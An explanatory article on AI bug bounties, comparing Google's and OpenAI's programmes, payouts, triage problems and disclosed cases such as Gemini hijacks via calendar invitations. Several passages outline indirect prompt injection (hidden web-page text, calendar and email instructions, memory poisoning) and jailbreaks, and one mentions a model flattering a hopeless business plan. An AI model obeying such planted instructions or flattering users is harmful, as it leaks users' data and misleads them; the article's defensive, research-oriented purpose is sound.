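# Bug bounties for AI vulnerabilities and the researchers who find them

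## What is a bug bounty, and what counts as an AI vulnerability?

A bug bounty, also called a vulnerability reward programme (VRP), is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in an organisation's products under published rules. Software and web companies have made such offers for many years, and the developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini now do too. OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a security flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

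A conventional bug is a mistake in code that an engineer can correct. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces answers from patterns learned from large amounts of text, and many of its failures do not come from a faulty line of code. Firms have therefore had to decide which kinds of AI misbehaviour count as vulnerabilities they will pay for, and their decisions differ.

### The course of a report

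In a hypothetical case, a firm sells a note-taking service with a built-in chatbot. A researcher, Ines, opens two accounts and finds that changing a number in a web address lets her read one account's saved chat from the other. She doesn't test this on anyone else's account. She sends the firm the steps and explains that any customer could read any other customer's chats. An engineer reproduces the problem, finds no earlier report of it and rates it as serious. The firm changes its server to check who is requesting a chat, pays Ines $2,000 and tells her the fix is live. A week later, she describes the flaw on her blog.

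The *scope* of a programme is the set of products and kinds of flaw for which it will pay. If the firm had left its chatbot out of scope, Ines might have earned nothing, however bad the flaw. *Triage*, the engineer's job in the story, means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. A *valid report* is one that the programme accepts as a real flaw within scope, but it does not always earn money. Mein (2012), in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*, counted more than 1,100 legitimate issues reported to Google's web programme, of which 730 qualified for a reward.

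Ines also practised *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time or a fix. Before she started, she would have checked the firm's rules for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow those rules. She followed a common condition by using two test accounts. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, allow researchers to target only their own accounts.

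Some companies run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites reports but doesn't pay for them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the public rules for reporting vulnerabilities at 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their rules, so a researcher who finds one must often guess whether the company wants to hear about it.

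### Four kinds of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a *flaw* as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is harmed. The definition covers at least four kinds of problem, which differ in who is harmed and in whether changing the code can fix them.

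Ines found an ordinary software bug in an AI product. The chatbot was not involved, and the same mistake could occur in an online photo album or bank. The victims are other customers, and fixing the code solves the problem. AI companies do have such bugs. The security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that made private chats readable, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an Italian report on OpenAI's programme.

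Indirect prompt injection is specific to AI. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and a prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools, to copy the ingredients of an online recipe into a shopping list. The page contains a line, in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to add ten pineapples, and the agent adds them. The victim is the agent's own user, who did nothing wrong and saw nothing odd. If the agent can also read and send the user's mail, an attacker may be able to use the same method for data exfiltration, which means sending private data from a system to someone not entitled to it.

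The developer can limit the damage with a code fix that requires confirmation before the agent buys or sends anything, but the model may still follow the planted line. It receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and its response depends on what Piao and colleagues call probabilistic rules learned from data. Further training can make the model follow such lines less often but can't rule it out. OpenAI (2026) therefore counts an attack of this kind as reportable only if the attacker's text succeeds against a victim's agent at least half the time.

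In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who may use any method to get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. For example, if a developer forbids its chatbot to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for the lines of a foul-mouthed parrot in a pirate play. That harms nobody, but help with a crime or a weapon can put people outside the conversation at risk. Developers can block a wording once they know of it, but another wording may still work. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's review of its first year of AI reports, acknowledges that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that stopping all of them may be infeasible. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many forbidden requests, is a more distinct target, and some developers pay for these separately.

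Finally, a model can produce harmful or biased output without an attacker. A picture generator that draws a woman every time someone asks for "a nurse" is reproducing a pattern from its training data. Such output harms the people it misrepresents, and a *hallucination* (a false statement that a model presents as fact) harms the reader who relies on it. An engineer can't fix these problems by correcting a single line of code. The developer can retrain the model on different data, filter its output or withdraw the feature, all of which are larger decisions than issuing a patch.

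### Security problems and safety problems

Firms usually call a problem a security issue when someone gains data or powers they aren't entitled to, and a safety issue when a system does harm even though everyone has stayed within their permissions. Google's rules on abuse contain a similar distinction, unrelated to AI. For example, an app may let people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. The feature works as intended, but without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of users. Google says a security loophole requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, so the firm has to guard against misuse while keeping the feature available.

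Firms have a second reason for the split, which is that safety issues don't fit the way bounties pay. Google pays the first person to report a given bug, so its staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same bug and how much harm it could do. They can do both easily with Ines's report. Google's staff explained that jailbreaks are harder because they typically affect only the user's own session, which obscures their impact on anyone else, and because nobody has a good rule for deciding when two of them are duplicates. OpenAI made a similar point when it opened its first programme in 2023, writing that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*).

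Piao and colleagues counted how often the companies in their sample listed particular AI flaws as in or out of scope. Five of their categories show the pattern.

| Flaw named in the rules | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws, so the counts are small, but companies are clearly most willing to accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of access. Amazon, for example, excluded hallucinations and similar issues, saying they have "no clear application security impact". Other companies objected that the behaviour was expected, or that nobody could reproduce it consistently.

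The labels "safety" and "security" overlap. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme. It classed the hijacking of a user's agent by hidden text as a safety issue, although the result, a leak of the user's private data, is a classic security failure. OpenAI staff may move a report from one programme to the other. Longpre and colleagues give *hazard* and *vulnerability* the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view that would remove much of the distinction, under which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever mechanism caused the leak. This view works well for prompt injection but is less useful for jailbreaks, where no data leaks and the user gets what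 they asked for.

The labels also don't rank flaws by harm. Google's staff wrote that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" while keeping them out of scope. When Piao and colleagues compared company rules with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, they found that most incidents concerned content safety, while the rules focused on technical vulnerabilities. The comparison is imperfect because journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, and they can notice an offensive answer more easily than a data theft. Even so, a flaw's exclusion from a bounty is poor evidence that it does little harm.

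### From web bugs to AI, 2010 to 2023

Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser early in 2010 and extended the offer to its websites, including YouTube, on 1 November, as Prince reported in *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications* (2010). Awards ran from $500 to $3,133.70. The offer also gave researchers permission, which mattered because they can take apart a browser on their own computers, but testing a live website means probing someone else's system, at legal risk. HD Moore, a well-known security researcher, called Google the first major company to invite attacks on its live online applications, in Dark Reading's *Google Offers Bucks For Bugs In Its Web Applications*. Most of the Google employees who guessed how many valid reports would arrive in the first week said about ten; 43 bug reports came in. Mein added that most of the early reporters had never filed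 a bug with Google before it offered money. But money, permission and publicity arrived together, so we can't tell from the surge which of them drew people in.

Bounty programs only gradually began to mention AI in their rules. The earliest mention that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope.

From 30 July to 6 August 2021, Twitter ran what it described as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty (Twitter, 2021). Users had complained in October 2020 that the software Twitter used to crop pictures for display did not treat everyone equally. The software relied on a *saliency model*, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. Twitter released the model's code and invited entrants to demonstrate harms. The winning entry altered faces, measured how the model's preference changed, and found that the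 model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants showed that the model seldom picked out people with white hair in group pictures and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. The prizes totalled $7,000 (Tech Brew, 2021).

The contest shows how much biased output differs from an ordinary bug. Twitter's security staff did not run it, and the company warned that it would close any bias report sent to its security bounty as "Not Applicable". The organisers had to devise a scheme for scoring different types of harm, which Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes as the most challenging part of their work. The results suggested that the model had often learned its biases from its training data, which recorded people's eye movements. Twitter had already started to show standard photos uncropped,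 and it continued to move away from automatic cropping rather than patch the model. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment's openness but judged it far short of addressing the harms of algorithmic bias.

AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) covered a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, on whether bounties suit such harms at all. Josh Kenway, Camille François and their co-authors interviewed people who had run security bounties, including the heads of HackerOne, one of the platforms that handle reports and payments for client firms. They found that companies were applying bounties to new problems without established practices to follow. Rockstar Games, for example, paid for reports of errors in the software that flags cheating players. They mainly cautioned that a bounty achieves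 little unless the organisation has staff and procedures to assess the reports it receives and act on them. They also observed that the platforms depend on the target companies for business and tend to favour them, for instance in decisions about whether a report may become public.

The large AI developers started with narrower programmes. OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 and Bugcrowd managing the reports. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* lists jailbreaks, hallucinations and "getting the model to say bad things to you" as out of scope. Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports on 26 October, after it and other companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July. The criteria depended on the consequence for a victim or for the company, and hardly at all on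 how strange the model's behaviour was. A prompt injection invisible to its victim was in scope if it changed the victim's account or belongings, and extracting training data counted if the data were sensitive and non-public. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session were out of scope.

### Withheld, reported and published

An attack method is *withheld* while its finder keeps it or sells it privately, *reported* once the finder has told the developer, and *published* when it is open to everyone. Ines withheld her method only until she wrote to the firm, and she published it a week after the repair.

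Reporting a vulnerability to the developer is distinct from publishing it, and programmes have different rules on publication. OpenAI's 2023 programme forbade researchers to disclose their submissions publicly, so the public might never learn of a reported method. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that the rule was "shortsighted", since flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix could still endanger people. Google pays only if researchers give it time to fix the flaw, but it does not try to prevent publication afterwards. Its staff describe this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks are posted directly on social media instead of being reported to the developer, partly because researchers cannot work out where to send them.

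None of the three words means that the flaw is gone. A developer may receive a report and leave the flaw in place, or fix it in a way that a small variation of the method gets around. Two people may also find the same method independently, and only one of them may report it. A bug like Ines's is soon fixed, which makes the method useless to both of them, but a jailbreak may still work for the person who kept it secret.

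## Which AI flaws do developers pay for, and how much?

Google and OpenAI both offer their highest rewards for flaws that give an attacker access to another person's account or data. They pay less for misuse of the service itself, and their public programmes exclude most cases where a model only gives a bad answer. The two firms differ in how they treat attacks that reach a victim through the model, such as indirect prompt injection, and a researcher's reward can depend heavily on how the firm classifies the attack.

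### Google's AI programme

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 and moved the AI rules from its older abuse programme into it. A report qualifies only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Ines's bug would not qualify even if she had found it in Gemini, because it did not involve the chatbot. Some other AI flaws belong in the separate programme for the Chrome browser, which now has its own reward categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

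Google pays most for a *rogue action*, an attack that changes a victim's account or data. *Google*, a German news report on the launch from heise, gives the example of a manipulated calendar entry that opens the smart shutters in someone's house or switches the lights on and off. The attacker puts an instruction in the entry, and the assistant follows it when reading the calendar. Google pays the second-highest amount for *sensitive data exfiltration*, such as when hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward the reader's other mail to a stranger.

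SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists several other kinds of flaws that Google pays for. Some let an attacker steal a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Others allow persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. An attacker might, for example, plant a false note in an assistant's memory so that it recommends the attacker's shop in every later conversation. Google also pays for flaws that let an attacker switch on server features without authorisation or make a service unavailable for a lasting period.

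Google pays for *phishing* flaws, which let a fraudster imitate a trusted site to obtain passwords or money, only under narrow conditions. The attacker must get HTML, the code that lays out a web page, onto a Google-branded site. The code must stay there and appear to other users, the page must lack a warning that a user made the content, and Google must consider the attack convincing. For example, if a researcher gets Gemini to produce a fake Google login form that only the researcher can see, Google does not pay because nobody else can fall for it. The flaw may qualify if the form appears on a Google page that strangers visit, because they have good reason to trust it.

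The reward also depends on the product. Google's *flagship* tier covers the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The *standard* tier covers those in AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other products with AI features fall into a third tier, called *other*. Under the terms announced in October 2025, a rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the *other* tier. Phishing and model theft earn at most $5,000, according to McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

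All these figures are base rewards. Google applies the same report multipliers as in its other programmes, which can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. A researcher receives $30,000 only for the highest-paying kind of flaw, in a flagship product, with the full multiplier, though some coverage of the launch described that sum as the base. Researchers must verify the flaw themselves and explain in plain language what threat it poses.

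A single panel now checks each report against both the security and the abuse tables and pays the highest reward that either allows, so researchers no longer risk losing money by filing a problem under the wrong heading.

Google's bounties aren't ranked by the value of what the victim loses. Google pays up to four times as much for a flaw that lets an attacker change a user's account as for one that lets an attacker steal a model's parameters, although a large model costs far more to create than one account is worth. The bounties may instead reflect how likely Google thinks an attack is, or how many users it could reach. They therefore indicate which reports Google wants most, but don't reliably show how much damage an attack could do.

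### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google's programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, direct prompt injection or alignment issues. A prompt injection is *direct* when the user types it, for instance by telling a homework helper to forget its instructions and write a love song. A model has an *alignment issue* when it fails to pursue what its developer or user wants, for example by praising a hopeless business plan because people like to hear praise.

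According to heise, the qualifying flaws include prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the state of the victim's account. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine were too broad in reporting that prompt injections were out of scope, without specifying which kind. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can earn $20,000, but the same instruction earns nothing when a user types it into their own chat, because it then has no victim other than the person who wrote it.

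Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it says the programme is meant to encourage people to report security vulnerabilities and abuse issues directly to Google in return for prompt and valuable rewards. Google asks people to report everything else through the product's feedback function. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) gives two reasons. The feedback function records details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model's version and the user's context. The remedy is also different, because these teams respond with long-term safety training that affects the whole model.

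The first reason is a weak argument against payment, because a bounty form could ask for the same details. The second is stronger. When Google pays for an ordinary bug, its engineers can fix it and know that it is fixed. If the remedy is more training on many examples, one more example may add little, and Google would have trouble telling whose example led to the improvement. Google's staff had already described a related difficulty in deciding whether two jailbreaks are duplicates.

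But the argument about training doesn't apply equally to every jailbreak. One that works across a class of dangerous requests is worth more to a developer than one that produces a single rude sentence. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks, in a private programme with a set test. So a developer can price a jailbreak if it defines the target narrowly enough, and Google's exclusion is a choice about the format of its open programme.

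### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI has two programmes for the kinds of flaws that Google pays for through one. Its Security Bug Bounty began in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by the time the second programme opened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It covers flaws that give users access to features, data or functions beyond their permissions, as Ines's bug clearly would. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, covers risks of abuse and harm, even when they involve no security vulnerability. The platform Bugcrowd hosts both programmes.

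*Agentic risks* are the most prominent part of the safety programme. They include hidden text that hijacks a user's agent. OpenAI will also consider reports of an agent performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or doing something else potentially harmful, if the researcher can show that the harm is plausible and material. The category includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Researchers who test an MCP connection must also obey the terms of any third party involved.

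OpenAI's rule that such a hijack must work at least half the time makes reports easier to check. If an attack succeeds half the time, a tester who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it succeeds 10% of the time, that chance is only 41%, and the tester may well conclude that the report is false. But attackers don't need such reliability. If 10,000 agents each read a malicious email once and one in ten obeys it, the attacker has 1,000 victims. The rule excludes this attack but accepts one that works every time and can reach only a handful of people.

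The second group of qualifying problems concerns *proprietary information*. OpenAI pays for model answers that reveal its confidential information about reasoning, and for other vulnerabilities that expose company secrets. These flaws harm OpenAI itself, much as the theft of a model's parameters harms Google.

*Account and platform integrity* covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a suspension or ban. For example, a spammer banned by OpenAI might find a reliable way to return under new names. The security programme would not reward a report of this method, because the spammer gains only the access any new customer has and so breaches no permissions, but OpenAI still has an interest in learning how it works.

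OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. It also excludes other ways around its content policy unless the researcher can demonstrate an effect on safety or abuse. It may pay, case by case, for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is close to Google's reasoning, since retraining a model is not a discrete step. OpenAI also runs private campaigns for certain types of harm, which researchers can apply to join.

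OpenAI did not give reward amounts when it announced the safety programme. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500, and OpenAI decides the amount in each case. The security programme's maximum base reward for a critical flaw is four times as high.

This gap matters most for indirect prompt injection. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page could make a user's agent send private emails to a stranger. Google would treat this as data exfiltration and pay up to $15,000 for it in a flagship product, before any bonus. OpenAI lists it under its safety programme, where the reported limit is $7,500. If a researcher obtained the same emails through a critical mistake in the code of ChatGPT's website, OpenAI's security programme could pay a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so a serious hijack may earn more than the safety limit,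 but researchers can't rely on that when deciding what to work on.

### How OpenAI calculates a security reward

OpenAI raised its highest security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the company also doubled its rewards for some access control flaws for the following five weeks. These included *insecure direct object references*, the kind of bug Ines found. The range rose from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000. Her imaginary $2,000 falls within both ranges.

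On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a more general increase. OpenAI grades flaws as medium, high, critical or exceptional. For the first three levels, the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average, Help Net Security reported. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the platform through which other firms use OpenAI's models, now has a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional flaw is still at most $100,000, though bonuses can add to it.

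OpenAI multiplies the base reward by up to three factors. One depends on the quality of the report, another on whether the flaw is in a feature to which OpenAI is giving priority, usually a new one, and the last on the researcher's level in a five-tier loyalty scheme. The company's best-paid example works out as follows:

$100,000 × 1.15 (report quality) × 1.30 (priority feature) × 1.15 (top loyalty tier) = $171,925

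Punto Informatico reports the first two factors and the total. It names the top loyalty tier, "31337" (a hacker's spelling of "elite"), but not its factor. The first two bonuses raise $100,000 to $149,500, and $171,925 divided by $149,500 gives a loyalty factor of exactly 1.15. A second example supports this inference. OpenAI lists an example reward of $51,577 under the new system for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, and $30,000 multiplied by the same three factors is $51,577.50.

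The widely reported $172,000 is this first example, rounded up. Clubic, a French technology site, points out that the figure is OpenAI's illustration of the new rules, not an actual payment. To receive it, a researcher would need an exceptional flaw in a priority feature, an excellent report and a long record with the programme. A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would get $149,500 for the same report, and at most $34,500 for a critical flaw in an older feature.

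For most researchers, the increase for critical flaws is likely to matter more than the maximum reward. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a one-click account takeover rises from $6,500 to $51,577, nearly eight times as much, while the largest reward for an exceptional flaw rises by 72%. The bonus for quality depends on a reliable *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of the flaw. OpenAI says a good demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it and what the effect would be, which helps engineers develop a fix.

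The new ranges also apply to reports that were awaiting a reward when OpenAI announced them. If OpenAI had paid for a flaw in the previous 30 days, it promised to pay any difference between the old and new rewards, counting the base and loyalty amounts.

### The payment to Parameter Labs

A few days before OpenAI changed its prices, Parameter Labs published the flaw for which it had received $5,000. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes how it worked. ChatGPT users can share a conversation by link, and an attacker could prepare a conversation that ran code in the ChatGPT session of anyone who opened its link. The code could list the victim's chats, read those the victim had never shared, send extracts to an outside server and take actions in the account. In an early version the victim also had to press a button, but the researchers later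 found a way to remove that step.

The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October 2026. OpenAI reproduced it and on 21 October raised its severity from P2 to P1, a higher priority. By 26 October the web versions of ChatGPT blocked the attack, and Parameter Labs published its account on 28 October. The researchers used only accounts they controlled and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against real users. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the reward might be low for a flaw with such potential reach.

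The flaw closely resembles the one-click account takeover in OpenAI's example. That example was worth $6,500 on the old scale, so the $5,000 Parameter Labs received was roughly in line with what OpenAI then paid. The example's new price of $51,577 is about ten times what Parameter Labs received, but it includes all three bonuses, so the researchers could now expect less than that.

The researchers may be entitled to more than the reported $5,000. OpenAI received the report on 18 October, and Infobae reported the reward on 2 November, so the award falls within the 30 days in which OpenAI promised to reconsider. If OpenAI treated the flaw as critical and gave the researchers the highest loyalty bonus, the total would be at most $34,500.

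The severity level affects the payout more than any of the bonuses. Punto Informatico cites a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional vulnerability, for which OpenAI already offered up to $100,000. Parameter Labs' flaw also exposed messages, but only those of people who opened a link. A researcher might argue that this condition hardly matters because so many people use shared links, while OpenAI could answer that an attack that required no action by the victim would be worse. Under the terms HotHardware described in 2025, OpenAI has sole discretion over a flaw's priority and impact, although it promises a full explanation if it lowers the rating.

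The largest AI rewards are much smaller than those for some phone vulnerabilities. In 2026 Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). That is 50 times the maximum in the AI programme Google announced in 2025, and nearly nine times OpenAI's best-paid example.

### Shared software and outside buyers

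The fault that Parameter Labs exploited was in MathLive, a library that provides an on-screen keyboard for mathematical formulas. The keyboard accepted messages from other windows without properly checking where they came from. MathLive changed the default setting on 31 October, which also protects other sites that adopt the new version. OpenAI paid because the fault exposed ChatGPT users. A researcher who found the same fault by reading MathLive's code, without connecting it to a product that had a bounty, might not have been paid.

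Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often has this problem because many companies depend on it and none is clearly responsible for paying. Google has a programme for its own open-source projects, but in October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there after a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The pause doesn't affect Google's AI programme. The bounty platform huntr specialises in open-source machine-learning software, which developers use to build and run models.

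Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs 0din, which buys reports of flaws in several firms' models. It has offered to buy jailbreaks, which Google and OpenAI exclude from their public programmes. Google objects to paying for jailbreaks partly because of how it would have to repair them. That concern doesn't apply to 0din, which doesn't repair the models, but 0din also can't guarantee that the developer will fix the flaws it buys. Microsoft has the more usual arrangement, a bounty for flaws in its own Copilot assistants.

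### What the main programmes do not buy

The table compares the open programmes of Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI security figures are those of November 2026.

| Programme | Target | Main exclusions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI VRP | Attacks through Google's AI products that affect accounts, data, models or services | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection, alignment issues | $20,000 base; $30,000 with multipliers |
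| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Access to data, features or functions beyond a user's permissions | Safety and abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities | $100,000 base; $171,925 in OpenAI's example |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact | $7,500, as reported |

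None of these programmes lists biased output or hallucination among the flaws it pays for. If a chatbot makes up a safe dose for a medicine, the person who takes it may be seriously harmed, but no attacker has broken into an account. A researcher could submit the flaw under OpenAI's case-by-case provision, but would have to propose a discrete fix. Bias is even harder to fit into the rules, because a single picture of a female nurse is unobjectionable and the bias shows only across many pictures.

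Google's and OpenAI's rules are clearest when the victim is a customer or the company itself, and they also give poor coverage to people who never use the product. Suppose someone gets an image generator to make a convincing picture of a neighbour stealing a parcel. The neighbour has no account to break into and no data in the system to leak. Google would direct a report about the picture to its feedback function, and OpenAI would pay only if the researcher could show a safety or abuse impact that met its other conditions.

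## How is a report checked, and why is that hard?

Ines's bug was easy to triage because it worked every time and had one cause in the server's code. Flaws in a model's behaviour often appear only some of the time and have no single cause in the code. Since early 2026, programmes have also received a flood of reports produced with AI tools, many of which describe flaws that don't exist.

### A report about Gemini in 2025

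Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that an attacker could hijack Google's Gemini assistants by sending the victim a calendar invitation, email or shared document containing instructions. The attack took effect when the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts, including one in which Gemini opened the windows of a flat.

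The researchers submitted a detailed report with videos through Google's bounty programme on 22 February 2025. They also wrote to several Google employees and asked them to pass it to the right people, which a newcomer without contacts at the company could not have done. Google asked them to wait 90 days before publishing so it could develop and deploy defences, and they agreed. Google's staff sent questions and met the researchers online on 6 March.

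The 90 days, counted from the day of the report, would have ended on 23 May. On 26 June, 124 days after the report, Google asked the researchers to include its response in their paper, which appeared in August. The response describes several defences rather than a single repair. Google made Gemini ask users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions. It had already been working on some of these defences and introduced them sooner than planned. Its staff tested the defences by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations.

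Neither the researchers' account of the disclosure nor Google's response mentions a severity rating or a reward. The security company Tenable's log of another Gemini report from the same spring includes both. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw that could let planted instructions send a user's location and saved information to an outsider. Tenable reported it on 16 April 2025, and the next day Google confirmed receipt and classed it as an abuse risk. Tenable asked for updates twice in May, but there were none. Google rated the severity on 5 June, 50 days after the report, and awarded a bounty on 12 June. It announced the fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked.

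### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

An engineer who followed Ines's steps would see the other account's chat on the first try. But a model can give different answers to the same request, so an engineer who follows a researcher's steps exactly may see nothing wrong. In its first year of AI reports, Google found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to reproduce a flaw. When that happened, its staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred tries.

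The number of tries they would need follows from a short calculation. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability that all of *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing the attack work at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the engineer has a 10% chance of seeing the flaw in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. The table shows how many tries are needed for at least a 95% chance.

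| Success rate of the attack | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If each try takes two minutes, because an agent has to open and read through a mailbox, 299 tries take about ten hours. Staff can automate some of this work, but they have to build the test before they know whether the flaw is real.

The same difficulty arises when engineers test a fix. Suppose a new defence lowers an attack's success rate from 10% to 0.5%. If an engineer then tries the attack 299 times, there is a 22% chance that every attempt will fail, and the engineer may conclude that the attack no longer works. An attacker who sends it to 10,000 people can still expect about 50 victims.

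Because OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time, its staff can skip most of these tries, but they can still misjudge attacks close to the limit. If they try an attack ten times, one that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding four times or fewer and looking ineligible. One that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and looking eligible. A researcher who reports 31 successes in 50 tries therefore gives the staff much better evidence than one who sends a video of a single success.

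More tries don't help if the engineer's test conditions differ from the researcher's. Google's staff explained that closely related models can respond differently to the same text. Results also depend on the *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer), additional training, and earlier messages in the conversation. A researcher's attack may work one time in three after a long chat and never in a new one. Google planned to look for ways to collect the details it needed without invading users' privacy.

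The model may also change before anyone checks the report. Google's staff noted that a flaw can disappear and later return as training changes. In late 2024, Microsoft's rules for its Copilot bounty required a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where an engineer can read the code to see whether the fault is still there. With a model, a routine update might stop an attack two days after a researcher reports it. Nobody can then easily tell whether the update removed the weakness or only made the attack's wording less effective, and the researcher may go unpaid for a flaw that returns a month later.

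### Deciding whether two reports describe one flaw

To tell if two reports of an ordinary bug are duplicates, staff can ask whether one change would fix both. If a second researcher had found Ines's flaw by changing the number in a different web address, the firm's new check would have stopped both researchers, so the second report would be a duplicate.

This test gives odd results for models. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 harmful outcomes in five classes, using attacks delivered through three channels (invitations, emails and documents). All the attacks relied on indirect prompt injection. A programme could count one flaw, three, five or 14. The researchers also proposed requiring the user's approval before an assistant uses several tools in a row, and listed this among the defences for all five classes. If a shared remedy makes flaws duplicates, all 14 outcomes might count as a single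 flaw.

Yair's firm, SafeBreach, later got past Google's defences and hijacked Gemini again, this time through notifications from messaging apps, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026). SafeBreach reported this privately too, and Google again responded with new defences. Although the cause was familiar, there is good reason to treat the second attack as a new flaw, because the existing fix had failed and Google had more work to do. A programme could adopt the rule of paying for any attack that gets past the current defences. But the rule would not help in the months before the first fix, when staff have no defence to test the second report against.

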